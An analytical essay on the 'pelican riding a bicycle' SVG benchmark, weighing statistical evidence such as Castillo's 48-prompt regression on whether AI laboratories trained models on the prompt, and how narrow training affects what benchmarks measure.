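Willison looks at the pelicans himself, so the test doesn't depend on a detector that could go out of date. But a better pelican is no longer a reliable sign of a better model.

Willison wrote in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (July 2026) that for the first year the drawings had shown "a surprising correlation" with how good the models were, but that the connection was now "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 had drawn better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, yet he did not believe GLM-5.2 was in Fable's class. This is his impression from a small number of drawings rather than a measured correlation that fell to zero, though he has looked at more of these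 pelicans than anyone.

An earlier sign was that the pelican drawings did not reflect what Willison considered the most important advance of the period. He credits Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, with making coding agents reliable enough for daily use. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) shows the pelicans these models drew. Claude's looked like a duck on a very oddly shaped frame, GPT's had a broken bicycle, and he called both "pretty terrible".

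He says this is because the prompt doesn't test whether a model can use tools reliably through a long conversation, which he thinks matters most in current models. Another likely reason is that the models people now compare are closer in ability. His first 16 ranged from very small models to the best available, so almost any test of competence would have put them in roughly the right order. Among the leading models of 2026, a particular strength or weakness in drawing can easily outweigh the difference in general ability.

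Models' general drawing ability has also improved a great deal. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) reports that models from the second half of the year tend to be much better at visual reasoning and at design through code. Gemini 4 Neon made Willison a good 1970s-style poster about the kakapo, a New Zealand parrot, though he had to point out text that didn't fit its box. A model with that skill will draw a good pelican whether or not anyone trained it on pelicans.

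By autumn, the drawings were good enough for some people to call the test finished. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, drew a pelican with a leg on each side of the frame, its feet on the pedals, a blue hat, and a fish in the basket. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) judged it the best he had seen from an Anthropic model. A Hacker News commenter, swalsh, asked for an animated version "now that it's a solved benchmark", and Willison had the model make one.

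"Solved" is a slight exaggeration. At the highest reasoning effort, that pelican took almost 14 minutes and cost $3.30. The model's drawings at the three lowest settings cost 10 to 13 cents each and were much plainer. Three days later, Willison (2026) found in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* that, below its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra still didn't reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame.

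The Astra grid also shows that the test can still separate some models. Willison thought every Astra pelican, including one drawn at Astra's lowest setting for less than 10 cents, looked better than the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Because he preferred all five Astra drawings, luck is a less likely explanation than it would be with only one. He now finds the test most useful for comparing models in one family or effort levels of one model.

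He also learns things that have little to do with the picture. Running the prompt makes him try each new model and confirms that it can write valid SVG with some sense of geometry, which is a bigger achievement for the small models that run on his laptop. He also gets a rough idea of cost. Kimi K3 used 13,241 reasoning tokens for a 3,417-token drawing, which cost 25 cents in total. The same run counted 95 input tokens for a prompt that OpenAI's software counts as 10, and even "hi" came to 86, so he suspects that about 85 tokens of hidden instructions precede every prompt.

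### Visual tests with room left

Models still score far below people on some visual tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what a picture or short video implies without showing directly. People answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%.

One question shows a striped flag and asks which way the wind is blowing. The correct answer is toward the camera. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered right to left on each of three attempts, according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an announcement from one of the companies behind the test.

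The models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and a judge model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against every point that a human annotator listed as necessary. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so not much of its original score can have come from guessing from the questions or repeating memorised answers. Of the failures they sorted by cause, 53% came from misreading something visible and only 5% from faulty reasoning about what the model had seen.

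A test may be unable to rank models with similar scores even when the top scores are well below the maximum. By the standard-error formula, two models scoring near 50% on 522 questions have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. GPT-6 Astra's 7-point lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is large enough, but Sol's 2-point lead over third-place Claude Opus 5.5 is not.

An overall score can also hide large differences between skills. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them but trailed Qwen 3.8 Max in colour perception. In counting, accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and every model failed the same 61.8% of the questions. Counting in general is therefore still unsolved, although models may have nearly solved counting steamless mugs in Google's test.

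A test can still be contaminated. The dataset for Humanity's Sixth Sense has a public page on Hugging Face, and Elorian's announcement includes six of the questions with their pictures and answers. A model could train on those questions and still score far below people.

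## Did laboratories train on the pelican prompt?

All the public evidence on whether any laboratory trained for the pelican test is indirect. For most of the test's history, people based their arguments on motive, the look of the drawings, and how easily outsiders could expose cheating. In July 2026, Dylan Castillo ran an experiment large enough to check several of these arguments.

### The case against

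Willison's main argument, from November 2025, is that a laboratory that trained on the prompt would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw many other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would make the cheating obvious. That should deter laboratories from training on the pelican prompt alone, but not from training on the whole range of animals and vehicles.

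The argument also depends on somebody checking carefully. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, admitted that he had only spot-checked at random, much less diligently than Castillo.

One of those spot checks shows that a single drawing can settle little. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, felt "a little glint of suspicion" when a 21 GB model on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7. He then used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle, and preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly for a code comment about the bird's sunglasses. Other people who saw both flamingos thought Opus's was clearly better. When someone else later asked both models for a sloth on a skateboard, Qwen's was barely recognisable and Opus's was much better.

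In June a spot check found the kind of gap that Willison had said would expose cheating. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, praised the Chinese model's animated pelican, which had a red scarf and a really good bicycle, but called its answer to "Generate an SVG of a NORTH VIRGINIA OPOSSUM ON AN E-SCOOTER" "just bad". The previous version, GLM-5.1, had drawn his favourite opossum of all time, so the model had got worse at the obscure prompt while remaining very good at the pelican.

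This evidence is still only one drawing per prompt, and an opossum may be hard to draw. *155 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"* (Willison, 2026) records that another Qwen model drew an outstanding pelican for its size, but drew a cat-like creature on a futuristic motorcycle for the opossum prompt. Even so, GLM-5.2 was the model of most interest when Castillo ran his experiment a month later.

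Willison also argued that if laboratories were training for the test, the training was going badly. In November 2025 he thought that even the best models' pelicans looked laughably awful. His favourite, by GPT-5, stood out because its bicycle had all the right pieces and the bird's legs reached the pedals. The poor quality of the drawings was fair evidence against a large and competent effort at the time, because the hibiscus painter described earlier got rid of most of its worst pictures within 110 training steps, and a big laboratory could run far more.

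Willison made the same argument in July 2026, saying he would expect much better results from a laboratory training for the benchmark. By the autumn the pelicans had become good, so the argument no longer held. The improvement could have come from training on the prompt or from general progress in SVG drawing.

Willison quotes a denial from OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model in whatever direction raises a score. The denial is more credible because it covers all SVG art, not just pelicans, so more of his colleagues could have contradicted it. But it covers only one company, which has an interest in the answer, and it dates from 2025, before GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. It also concerns only deliberate optimisation, so it would be true even if OpenAI's web crawls contained many pelican drawings.

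### The case for

Laboratories have a motive to train on the prompt, since a good pelican is free publicity and a few hundred drawings would cost very little. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article about a later model from GLM's developer, Z.ai, describes subtle benchmaxxing as the industry standard at a remarkable number of laboratories. It reports that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on.

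The same article says that Z.ai's scores on public indices directly affect its share price. The pelican test has no official score to include in an index, so laboratories have less financial motive to train on it than on a coding benchmark, and getting caught would be more embarrassing. The suspicion that a vendor sells such drawings rests on the same motive, and no sample file or contractor's account supports it.

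Some drawings from different companies' models share details that the prompt doesn't mention. Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew a pelican in a red scarf on a red bicycle, on a grey road under a yellow sun. Willison's collection has a very similar scene from Tencent's Hy4 Preview, without the scarf. In the same collection, several of Google's models and one of Alibaba's drew fish in the bicycle's basket.

This pattern would appear if the companies had all bought the same drawings, or if their models decorate every animal in much the same way. Models also choose some decorations while working on the answer. The reasoning text that Hy4 generated before drawing lists a helmet, a cycling cap and sunglasses as options, with a "no" to the sunglasses. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how the same models draw other animals.

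### Castillo's grid of 48 prompts

Tom Gally had already tested nine models on 30 similar prompts, including an octopus operating a pipe organ and a starfish driving a bulldozer, according to *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025). Unrelated scenes like these can show which models draw well, but not whether a model is unusually good at drawing pelicans or bicycles in particular.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, paired each of eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with each of six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). The famous pelican-on-a-bicycle prompt is one of the 48 combinations, and the other 47 have almost the same wording.

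He ran every prompt three times on seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. That made 1,008 drawings. If a model returned no usable SVG, he asked again until it did, which took 11 retries in total.

GPT-5.6 Luna judged one picture at a time, giving separate marks from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action. The drawing's score is the average of the three marks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then recorded which way each animal faced and what else was in the picture.

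Castillo also looked through the drawings before analysing the scores. Only one pelican on a bicycle, GLM-5.2's first, seemed slightly better to him than the rest of its model's grid, and he wasn't sure about it because the same batch had a "pretty cool heron on a skateboard".

In the raw scores, the pelican came sixth of the eight animals, behind the cat, whale, raccoon, heron and antelope. The bicycle came second from last among the vehicles, almost tied with the plane. The plane did badly partly because some models interpreted "plane" as a flat surface, and 25 of its 168 pictures had no recognisable vehicle. The word "bicycle" has no such ambiguity, but the judge found a missing or disconnected part, such as the frame or a pedal, in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

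A low rank doesn't rule out training, since a laboratory could improve a very hard drawing and still leave it worse than an easy one. Castillo therefore fitted a regression, which splits each drawing's score into parts:

```
score = L(laboratory) + D(animal, vehicle)
      + P(laboratory) × pelican
      + B(laboratory) × bicycle
      + C(laboratory) × pelican × bicycle
      + noise
```

Here *pelican* is 1 if the prompt has a pelican and 0 if it doesn't, and *bicycle* works the same way. The last product is therefore 1 only for the famous prompt.

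| Term | What it absorbs | Training that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| L | How well the laboratory's model draws in general | All SVG drawing |
| D | How hard each combination is for the average laboratory | The pelican prompt, at every laboratory |
| P | One laboratory's extra score on pelicans | Pelicans on many vehicles |
| B | One laboratory's extra score on bicycles | Bicycles with many riders |
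| C | One laboratory's extra score on the famous combination, beyond P and B | The famous prompt alone |

Suppose a laboratory beats the average one by 0.2 points on ordinary prompts, by 0.3 on pelicans with other vehicles, and by 0.1 on bicycles with other riders. Then L is 0.2, P is 0.1 and B is −0.1, so the model predicts a lead of 0.2 on the pelican-on-a-bicycle prompt. If the actual lead is 0.6, the remaining 0.4 is C.

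Castillo found no statistically significant pelican effect. The seven values of P ran from −0.11 to +0.14, and the smallest p-value was 0.25, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large a quarter of the time. The bicycle effects ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The largest positive effect for the combination of pelican and bicycle was GLM-5.2's, at +0.35, with a p-value of 0.12.

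Only Gemini's bicycle effect passed the usual 5% threshold, with a p-value of 0.022. But Castillo ran 21 tests, so about one false positive would be expected by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 66%. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.002. Gemini's result may still be real, since Google is known to have invested in SVG drawing, but drawing bicycles better whatever the rider would not be evidence of training on pelicans.

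GLM-5.2's +0.35 is also unremarkable, because the highest of seven values this noisy would average about +0.4 even if none of the laboratories had any real effect. The bad opossum drawing Willison got from GLM-5.2 gave some reason to suspect it in advance, so it is fair to look at that model alone as well. Its p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to +0.8, which is consistent with no boost or quite a big one.

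### How large a boost the experiment could miss

Castillo puts the average 95% interval at about ±0.6 points, so the standard error is about 0.31. A true effect would have to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 0.86 points, to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. The experiment would detect a true boost of 0.6 points about half the time and a true boost of 0.3 points only about 16% of the time.

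A gain of 0.86 points is large on this scale, because the judge would have to raise its marks for the animal, the vehicle and the action by nearly a full grade each. A model that would otherwise have averaged more than 4.14 on the famous prompt could not gain that much, because the scale stops at 5.

The ±0.6 figure appears to describe only the effects on the famous combination, each of which depends heavily on three drawings. The p-values for Gemini's and Grok's bicycle effects imply intervals of about ±0.23, and the intervals for the pelican effects should be similar because both kinds of effect are estimated from many more drawings. The experiment could therefore detect a general pelican boost of around 0.35 points 80% of the time. This makes it much better evidence that no laboratory bought a varied set of pelican drawings than that none trained on the famous prompt alone.

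With about 25 drawings per prompt from each model instead of three, the test could detect a boost on the famous prompt as small as 0.3 points, down from 0.86. Castillo spent roughly $80, so the larger version would cost about $670 at the same prices.

The judge model is a separate problem. Castillo didn't check how often it gave the same drawing the same mark twice, and did little to align its marks with human judgement. It also belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra. Castillo argues that a bias towards one laboratory's style would raise the marks across that laboratory's whole grid, which L absorbs. That is right unless the bias is specific to how one laboratory draws pelicans.

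Castillo's choice of models also limits his results. He tested OpenAI's Terra, the middle size of its family, but not the larger Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He also tested Claude Sonnet 5, but it was unlikely to have been trained on the prompt, since Willison reports that it identified its own pelican as a goose. The results stop at July 2026, before most of the pelicans that made people call the test solved.

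### A boost that every laboratory shares

A larger limitation is that the regression compares each laboratory with the average one. If all seven had trained on the prompt and each had gained a full point, D would rise by a point for that combination, every C would stay at zero, and the table of results would look the same as if none had trained.

The regression would underestimate a gain that only some laboratories share. Suppose *k* of the seven trained on the famous prompt and each gained *b* points. The regression would show an effect of *b*(1 − *k*/7) for those laboratories and −*bk*/7 for the rest. If one laboratory trained on the prompt, the regression would show 86% of its gain, so the true gain would have to be about one point, rather than 0.86, for an 80% chance of detection. If four did, a one-point gain would show up as +0.43 at each of them, and the experiment would usually fail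 to detect it.

The raw ranking gives some evidence against a large shared boost. If a combination's difficulty were just the animal's difficulty plus the vehicle's, the pelican on a bicycle would rank below the 29 combinations whose animal and vehicle are both equal or better, and above the five whose animal and vehicle are both equal or worse. That would put it between 30th and 43rd. It came 42nd, near the bottom of that range, whereas a boost to this combination should have pushed it up.

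This is only a rough check. The animal and vehicle rankings use separate marks, while the ranking of combinations uses the average of all three marks. Seating a pelican on a bicycle may also be harder than the separate rankings suggest, which could hide a boost from training on the prompt. If every laboratory had trained on pelicans in general, the pelican's rank would already include the benefit. The pelican ranked between the two birds most like it, below the heron and above the flamingo, so any such benefit was not very large.

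Illustrators who had never seen the models' drawings could provide a better baseline by rating how hard each of the 48 scenes is to build from SVG shapes. If the models did much better on the pelican on a bicycle than on scenes with similar ratings, that would suggest a boost shared across models. However, what is hard for people may not be hard for models. Castillo expected antelopes to be hard and otters to be easy, but the antelope finished ahead of the otter.

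Comparing new models with ones older than the prompt avoids that problem. Willison published the prompt on 25 October 2024, so a model released before then can't have learned from his post or anything it inspired. Suppose a new model scored 2.4 points higher than an old one on the pelican on a bicycle, but an average of only 1.8 points higher on the other 47 combinations. The extra 0.6 points would be a sign of training on the prompt, even if every current laboratory had done it.

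The old drawings were very bad, though, and if a judge gives nearly all of them a 1, the scores don't show which scenes were hardest. Scenes that started lower also have more room to improve. The fairest comparison would be with other combinations that the old models drew as badly as the pelican. Meta's Llama models, some of which Willison tested in his first batch, would be convenient for this because people can still download old versions.

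### Why every pelican faced right

All 21 of Castillo's pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination faced the same way every time. People who think models have memorised a particular picture had already pointed out this tendency.

Across all animals, 81% of the bicycle drawings faced right. If each pelican drawing had the same chance of facing right, the chance that all 21 would do so is 0.81²¹, or about 0.012. But pelicans also tend to face right on other vehicles, so the chance for a pelican on a bicycle should be higher than 81%, which would make the result less surprising.

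Castillo's percentages allow an estimate of how often pelicans on bicycles would face right, without using the suspicious drawings. About 74% of pelicans on other vehicles faced right, as did 78% of other animals on bicycles and 53% of drawings with neither a pelican nor a bicycle. These are odds of roughly 2.8, 3.6 and 1.14 to 1. If the pelican and the bicycle affect the odds independently, the expected odds for a pelican on a bicycle are 2.8 × 3.6 / 1.14, or nearly 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. The chance that all 21 would face right is then 0.9²¹, or about 0.11.

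Even that may overstate how surprising the result is, since three drawings from one model are not independent. If each model always repeated its choice of direction, there would be only seven independent choices, and the chance of unanimity would be 0.9⁷, or 48%.

Castillo adds that with 48 combinations to look through, he isn't surprised that one was unanimous. Antelopes and pelicans on scooters each faced right in 20 of 21 drawings, and herons on bicycles did in 19. If antelopes, herons and pelicans each face right 90% of the time on both scooters and bicycles, the chance that at least one of those six combinations is unanimous is about 50%.

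This last argument is weaker than it looks, because people had already singled out the unanimous combination. 0.11 is a fairer figure than 50% for a prediction made in advance, but it is still weak evidence.

The decorations didn't suggest training on the prompt either. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, 38% of otters on planes wore scarves, and 38% of cats on bicycles had a basket. Every combination, including the pelican on a bicycle, had some objects that appeared more often with it than with the others, and Castillo found nothing unusual about the pelican's set. Laboratories are unlikely to have trained models to draw otters in scarves for the sake of the pelican prompt, so at least some of these additions must have another source. The fish in the baskets became common in the pelicans that Willison published from August, after the experiment, and nobody seems to have checked whether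 models draw them with herons too.

### The change in GLM's pelicans

GLM's pelicans changed style suddenly between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, becoming more like those from OpenAI and Anthropic. This change is harder to dismiss as a habit that all models share. In Willison's grid, the GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 pelicans look alike at all three effort levels, so the evidence for the change isn't limited to one odd drawing.

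Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain comes from post-training. The change in style therefore can't have come from pretraining on a newer web crawl with more pelicans in it. It must have come from fine-tuning examples, reinforcement learning, or other models' outputs that Z.ai used in either.

The obvious suspicion is that GLM was distilled from an American model. Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason for GLM's progress, because Z.ai credits reinforcement learning on a larger and more varied set of tasks, and a developer can't simply distil those tasks or the systems that run them. But that argument is about coding ability, and a drawing style might take far less data to copy.

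The same article also reports that American data companies increasingly sell to Chinese laboratories, which could mean that models from both countries are trained on many of the same purchased tasks, with the same automatic scoring. If some of those tasks involve web design or illustration, the models could draw similar pelicans without having been trained on each other's drawings. The article describes the size of this trade as uncertain and doesn't mention SVG.

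Neither route requires training on the pelican prompt, and the quality of the drawings suggests that Z.ai didn't train GLM-5.3 on it. Willison had preferred GLM-5.2's pelican to those of stronger models, but he called GLM-5.4's "not great" and found GLM-5.3's similar in quality. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on the prompt, its pelican probably wouldn't have been worse than GLM-5.2's.

The weights of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are open, so anyone with enough hardware could run Castillo's grid on both models. If the otters on boats changed style as much as the pelicans did, the cause was something general in the post-training. A change in only the pelicans would suggest that Z.ai trained on the pelican prompt.

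## Training on the whole kind of task

Castillo's grid can show that a model is unusually good at drawing pelicans on bicycles, but not why a model draws everything well. Suppose one laboratory trains a new model on thousands of drawings of animals on vehicles, another trains one on every kind of SVG drawing, and a third does no drawing training but builds a more capable model. If each model gains half a point on all 48 prompts, the regression will show the same general improvement in drawing for all three.

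More drawings per prompt wouldn't help. The evaluator needs prompts from outside the grid, such as the floor plan.

Training models on SVG as a whole is ordinary research and doesn't require pelican drawings. *Reason-SVG* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model on SVG examples, then running 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning in which one model scores how well the rendered picture matches the request and another scores how attractive it is. *RefineSVG* (2026), which is about converting images to SVG, adds training in which the model receives a rendering of its own drawing and corrects the code.

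### Google's investment in SVG

The best public evidence of such a programme at a large laboratory concerns Google. The company released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and its announcement listed animated SVGs first among the model's practical uses. Google's reason was that graphics drawn with code stay sharp at any size and take up much less space than video.

Jeff Dean's video, released with the same model, showed a pelican riding a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle kickflipping a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*). The video looks like a reply to the spot checks Willison had threatened three months earlier. Willison gave the Gemini team "top marks" for showing something their older models couldn't do.

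The video is good evidence against training on the pelican prompt alone, but all six scenes show animals on vehicles, so it is no evidence against training on that whole category. Google also chose the scenes, and nobody outside the company knows how many attempts it discarded.

Willison also had a more demanding pelican prompt, which asks for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage on a correctly shaped bicycle. A week before the video, Gemini 3 Deep Think answered the short prompt with the best pelican he had seen up to then (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). Its answer to the longer prompt had a huge inflated red throat, and Gemini described the bird in the picture as a mix of pelican and frigatebird. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with brown feathers, a maroon head and code comments about the colours of a breeding pelican's pouch. Practice at drawing birds on bicycles wouldn't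 teach a model those colours, so the longer prompt tests some knowledge that the short one doesn't.

Willison doubted that laboratories were training for the benchmark, but in July 2026 he made an exception for Google, writing that there was a chance Gemini had "optimized for any combination of an animal on a vehicle". By October he was more definite about Google's broader work on SVG. When Gemini 4 Argon came out, he expected excellent pelicans and got them, and he called Google the only laboratory whose staff he knew had "invested in SVG specifically".

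He didn't name those staff or describe their work, and Google's announcement gives no details of the training. "Invested" could mean a large set of purchased drawings, a reward for good renderings, or just an internal test that somebody watched closely. Other laboratories may have done the same work without telling anyone.

### How far an improvement carries

Even without an account from the people who trained Gemini, an evaluator can check how far its improvement extends beyond the famous prompt. The tests can start with the prompt itself and move to increasingly different tasks, ending with ones that involve no drawing.

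| Where the new model is tested | Example | What a gain that reaches this far and no further suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt | A pelican on a bicycle | Training on the prompt or on copied answers |
| The same form | A dachshund driving a limousine | Training on animals on vehicles |
| Any SVG | An octopus at a pipe organ, an icon, a floor plan | Training on SVG drawing as a whole |
| Other drawing code | A city in three.js, a 3D library for web pages, or an egg in the modelling program Blender | Better design through code in general |
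| Visual reasoning without drawing | Judging the wind from a striped flag | A generally more capable model, or separate training for such questions |

Gains will rarely stop at a clear boundary as prompts become less like the public test, so the evaluator has to look at how quickly they shrink. If a new model beats the old one by 1.2 points on the pelican, 1.1 on the dachshund and 0.3 on the octopus, but doesn't beat it in three.js, the laboratory probably trained it on drawings of animals on vehicles. The comparison also needs prompts on which the old model did about equally badly. Otherwise, the gain may be smaller on icons, for example, only because the old model already drew them well.

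Tom Gally's 30 prompts are useful for testing SVG drawing in general, because hardly anyone knows them. *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.1 built and Gally paid for, shows drawings by ten models from 2025 and six from 2026. The 2026 run covers only the first ten prompts so far, and only one of those, a starfish driving a bulldozer, is clearly an animal on a vehicle. The others include a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock, a hedgehog playing an accordion and a penguin juggling chainsaws, so a laboratory that had bought only drawings of animals on vehicles would get limited help with them.

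Different laboratories' models did best in the two examples from 2025 that Willison described. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview drew the best steam engine, in a picture of a butterfly inspecting one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the best excavator, with a blobby sloth at the controls.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have models in both runs, so a judge could score the old and new drawings for the ten shared prompts and compare each laboratory's average gain with its gain on the pelican. This would need more than one pelican from each model, because Castillo's error bars imply that scores for a single drawing vary by about half a point. With one pelican from each model, the standard error of the comparison is √(0.5² × 2 × (1 + 1/10)), or about 0.74 points, so only a gap of roughly 1.5 points would be distinguishable from chance. With ten pelicans from each, a gap of about 0.6 would be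 enough.

All of Gally's prompts still put a living thing next to an object, but SVG has many other uses. *InternSVG* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that also covers icons, chemistry diagrams, animations and editing. Skill at drawing pelicans would help little with one of its editing tasks, which is to replace a man in a drawing with a woman with a bob haircut while leaving the colours and layout unchanged.

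Informal evidence suggests that Google's models have improved at drawing well beyond animals on vehicles. In koenvangilst.nl's *Gemini Paints Sunflowers in SVG*, a user found Gemini 3.1 Pro's SVG versions of modern art clearly better than those of older and rival models.

The gain seems to extend to other drawing code. Since November, Willison has asked new models for a three.js animation in which Yonkers, a city next to New York, stands up as a giant robot and stomps around Manhattan. He thought Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 handled the transformation better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pelican he had liked. But he ran the models through different companies' coding tools, which may account for some of the difference.

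Many demonstrations in other drawing code are less informative than they look because the subject is still the pelican. GPT-6 Astra made one for Willison in Blender, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made him one in WebGL, the browser's 3D graphics system. A model could reuse much of what it had learned about that scene, such as where the feet go. The Fabergé egg that Gemini 4 Argon made for him in Blender is better evidence of a general skill because it changes the subject as well as the code.

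Results on tests that involve no drawing are harder to interpret. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro on two relevant benchmarks. The score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC grid puzzles, rose from 31.1% to 77.1%. The score on MMMU-Pro, a test of understanding images and text together, was effectively unchanged, going from 81.0% to 80.5%. So the new model was better at SVG animation and much better at solving puzzles, but no better at answering questions about pictures. Both scores would fit if Google improved the model's general reasoning without improving its perception, or if it trained separately for drawing and for puzzles.

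### An image generator trained on GenEval's task

Researchers who train a model themselves can measure this kind of transfer directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, did so with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with public weights. They generated training prompts with GenEval's scripts, removed any that matched the test prompts (including those that only swapped the order of the two objects), and used GenEval's scorer for the reward.

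The reward gave partial credit. For prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, the reward was 1 − |*drawn* − *requested*| / *requested*, so drawing three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. For prompts that specified colours or positions, the model got part of the reward for drawing the right number of objects and the rest for also getting the colour or position right.

Training aimed directly at the benchmark raised the model's GenEval score from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The training prompts were weighted toward the model's weakest areas. Seven of every 17 were about relative position, where accuracy rose from 24% to 99%.

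The gain also carried over to things that the model had not practised:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval-style prompts with 20 kinds of object absent from training | 64% | 90% |
| Five or six objects, after training on two to four | 13% | 48% |
| T2I-CompBench++, left-right and up-down positions | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| T2I-CompBench++, number of objects | 0.593 | 0.675 |
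| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |

On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, scores rose most for position, the skill that had received the most training, and fell slightly for texture, which had received none. The model had learned a real skill in placing and counting objects, but its 32-point rise on GenEval was a poor measure of how much it had improved at other skills.

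The same detector supplied the reward and the final score, so some of the rise on GenEval may come from the model learning to draw objects that this detector recognises. Kamath and colleagues found that the detector rejects many good pictures. However, the model also improved on the separate benchmark, so this probably does not explain the whole rise.

Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of the model that both reached 95% on GenEval, one trained with a penalty in the reward for moving too far from the original model and one trained without it. On unrelated prompts, the original model scored 4.07 for picture quality and the version with the penalty scored 4.01. The version without the penalty scored 2.77, a large drop that its GenEval score didn't reflect.

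The range of tasks a developer targets seems to matter a lot. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment with over 500 language models, in which researchers chose web pages for pretraining by their similarity to examples from benchmarks. Targeting ten standard benchmarks gave the best scores on those ten but somewhat weakened broader abilities. Targeting 39 other benchmarks instead still gave competitive scores on the ten. By analogy, a laboratory that trained a model on icons, charts, maps and cartoons might get a good drawing of a pelican without targeting pelicans.

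### A real skill and a worse indicator

The case for training on SVG as a whole is that people use SVG. A web designer who asks Gemini for an animated logo gets a better one, whether or not the well-known pelican test prompted the training. Even the narrow training in *Flow-GRPO* produced skills that carried over to new objects, and training on all kinds of SVG should produce more such skills.

The objection is that few people looked at the pelican drawings to choose a model for illustration. They were interested in the test because its results were linked with general ability, and that link could last only while laboratories were not working on drawing directly. A developer with a fixed budget may even give up some of the general ability that people thought they were measuring to improve drawing, as the web-page experiment suggests.

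A small calculation helps to locate the damage. Suppose a model's pelican score is its general ability plus the effect of its maker's direct investment in drawing, and that the two are unrelated. Across laboratories, the correlation between pelican score and general ability is then

```
correlation = G / √(G² + S²)
```

where G is the standard deviation of general ability across laboratories and S is the standard deviation of the effect of investment. If every laboratory gets the same benefit from investing, S is zero and the correlation is perfect, however large that benefit is. If S equals G, the correlation is 0.71. If S is twice G, it is 0.45. Real scores also contain noise and have a maximum, so the actual figures would be lower.

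Under this model, the pelican test becomes a worse indicator when laboratories invest unequally. Google is the only laboratory known to have invested, which is close to the worst case for comparing Gemini with Claude or GPT. The narrower spread of ability among the leading models also shrinks G, making the test an even worse indicator.

The objection therefore seems stronger than the defence for the pelican test. It is weaker against GenEval, because nobody used GenEval to decide which model writes the best code.

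### Giving every model the same practice

If unequal practice is the problem, evaluators could give every model the same practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed this for language benchmarks in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first posted in July 2024. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, and they distinguish it from training on test items. They regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

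They tested 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

```
accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + noise
```

*C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the amount at which models start to do better than guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

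Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both leads fell to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent progress had come from more training on the task.

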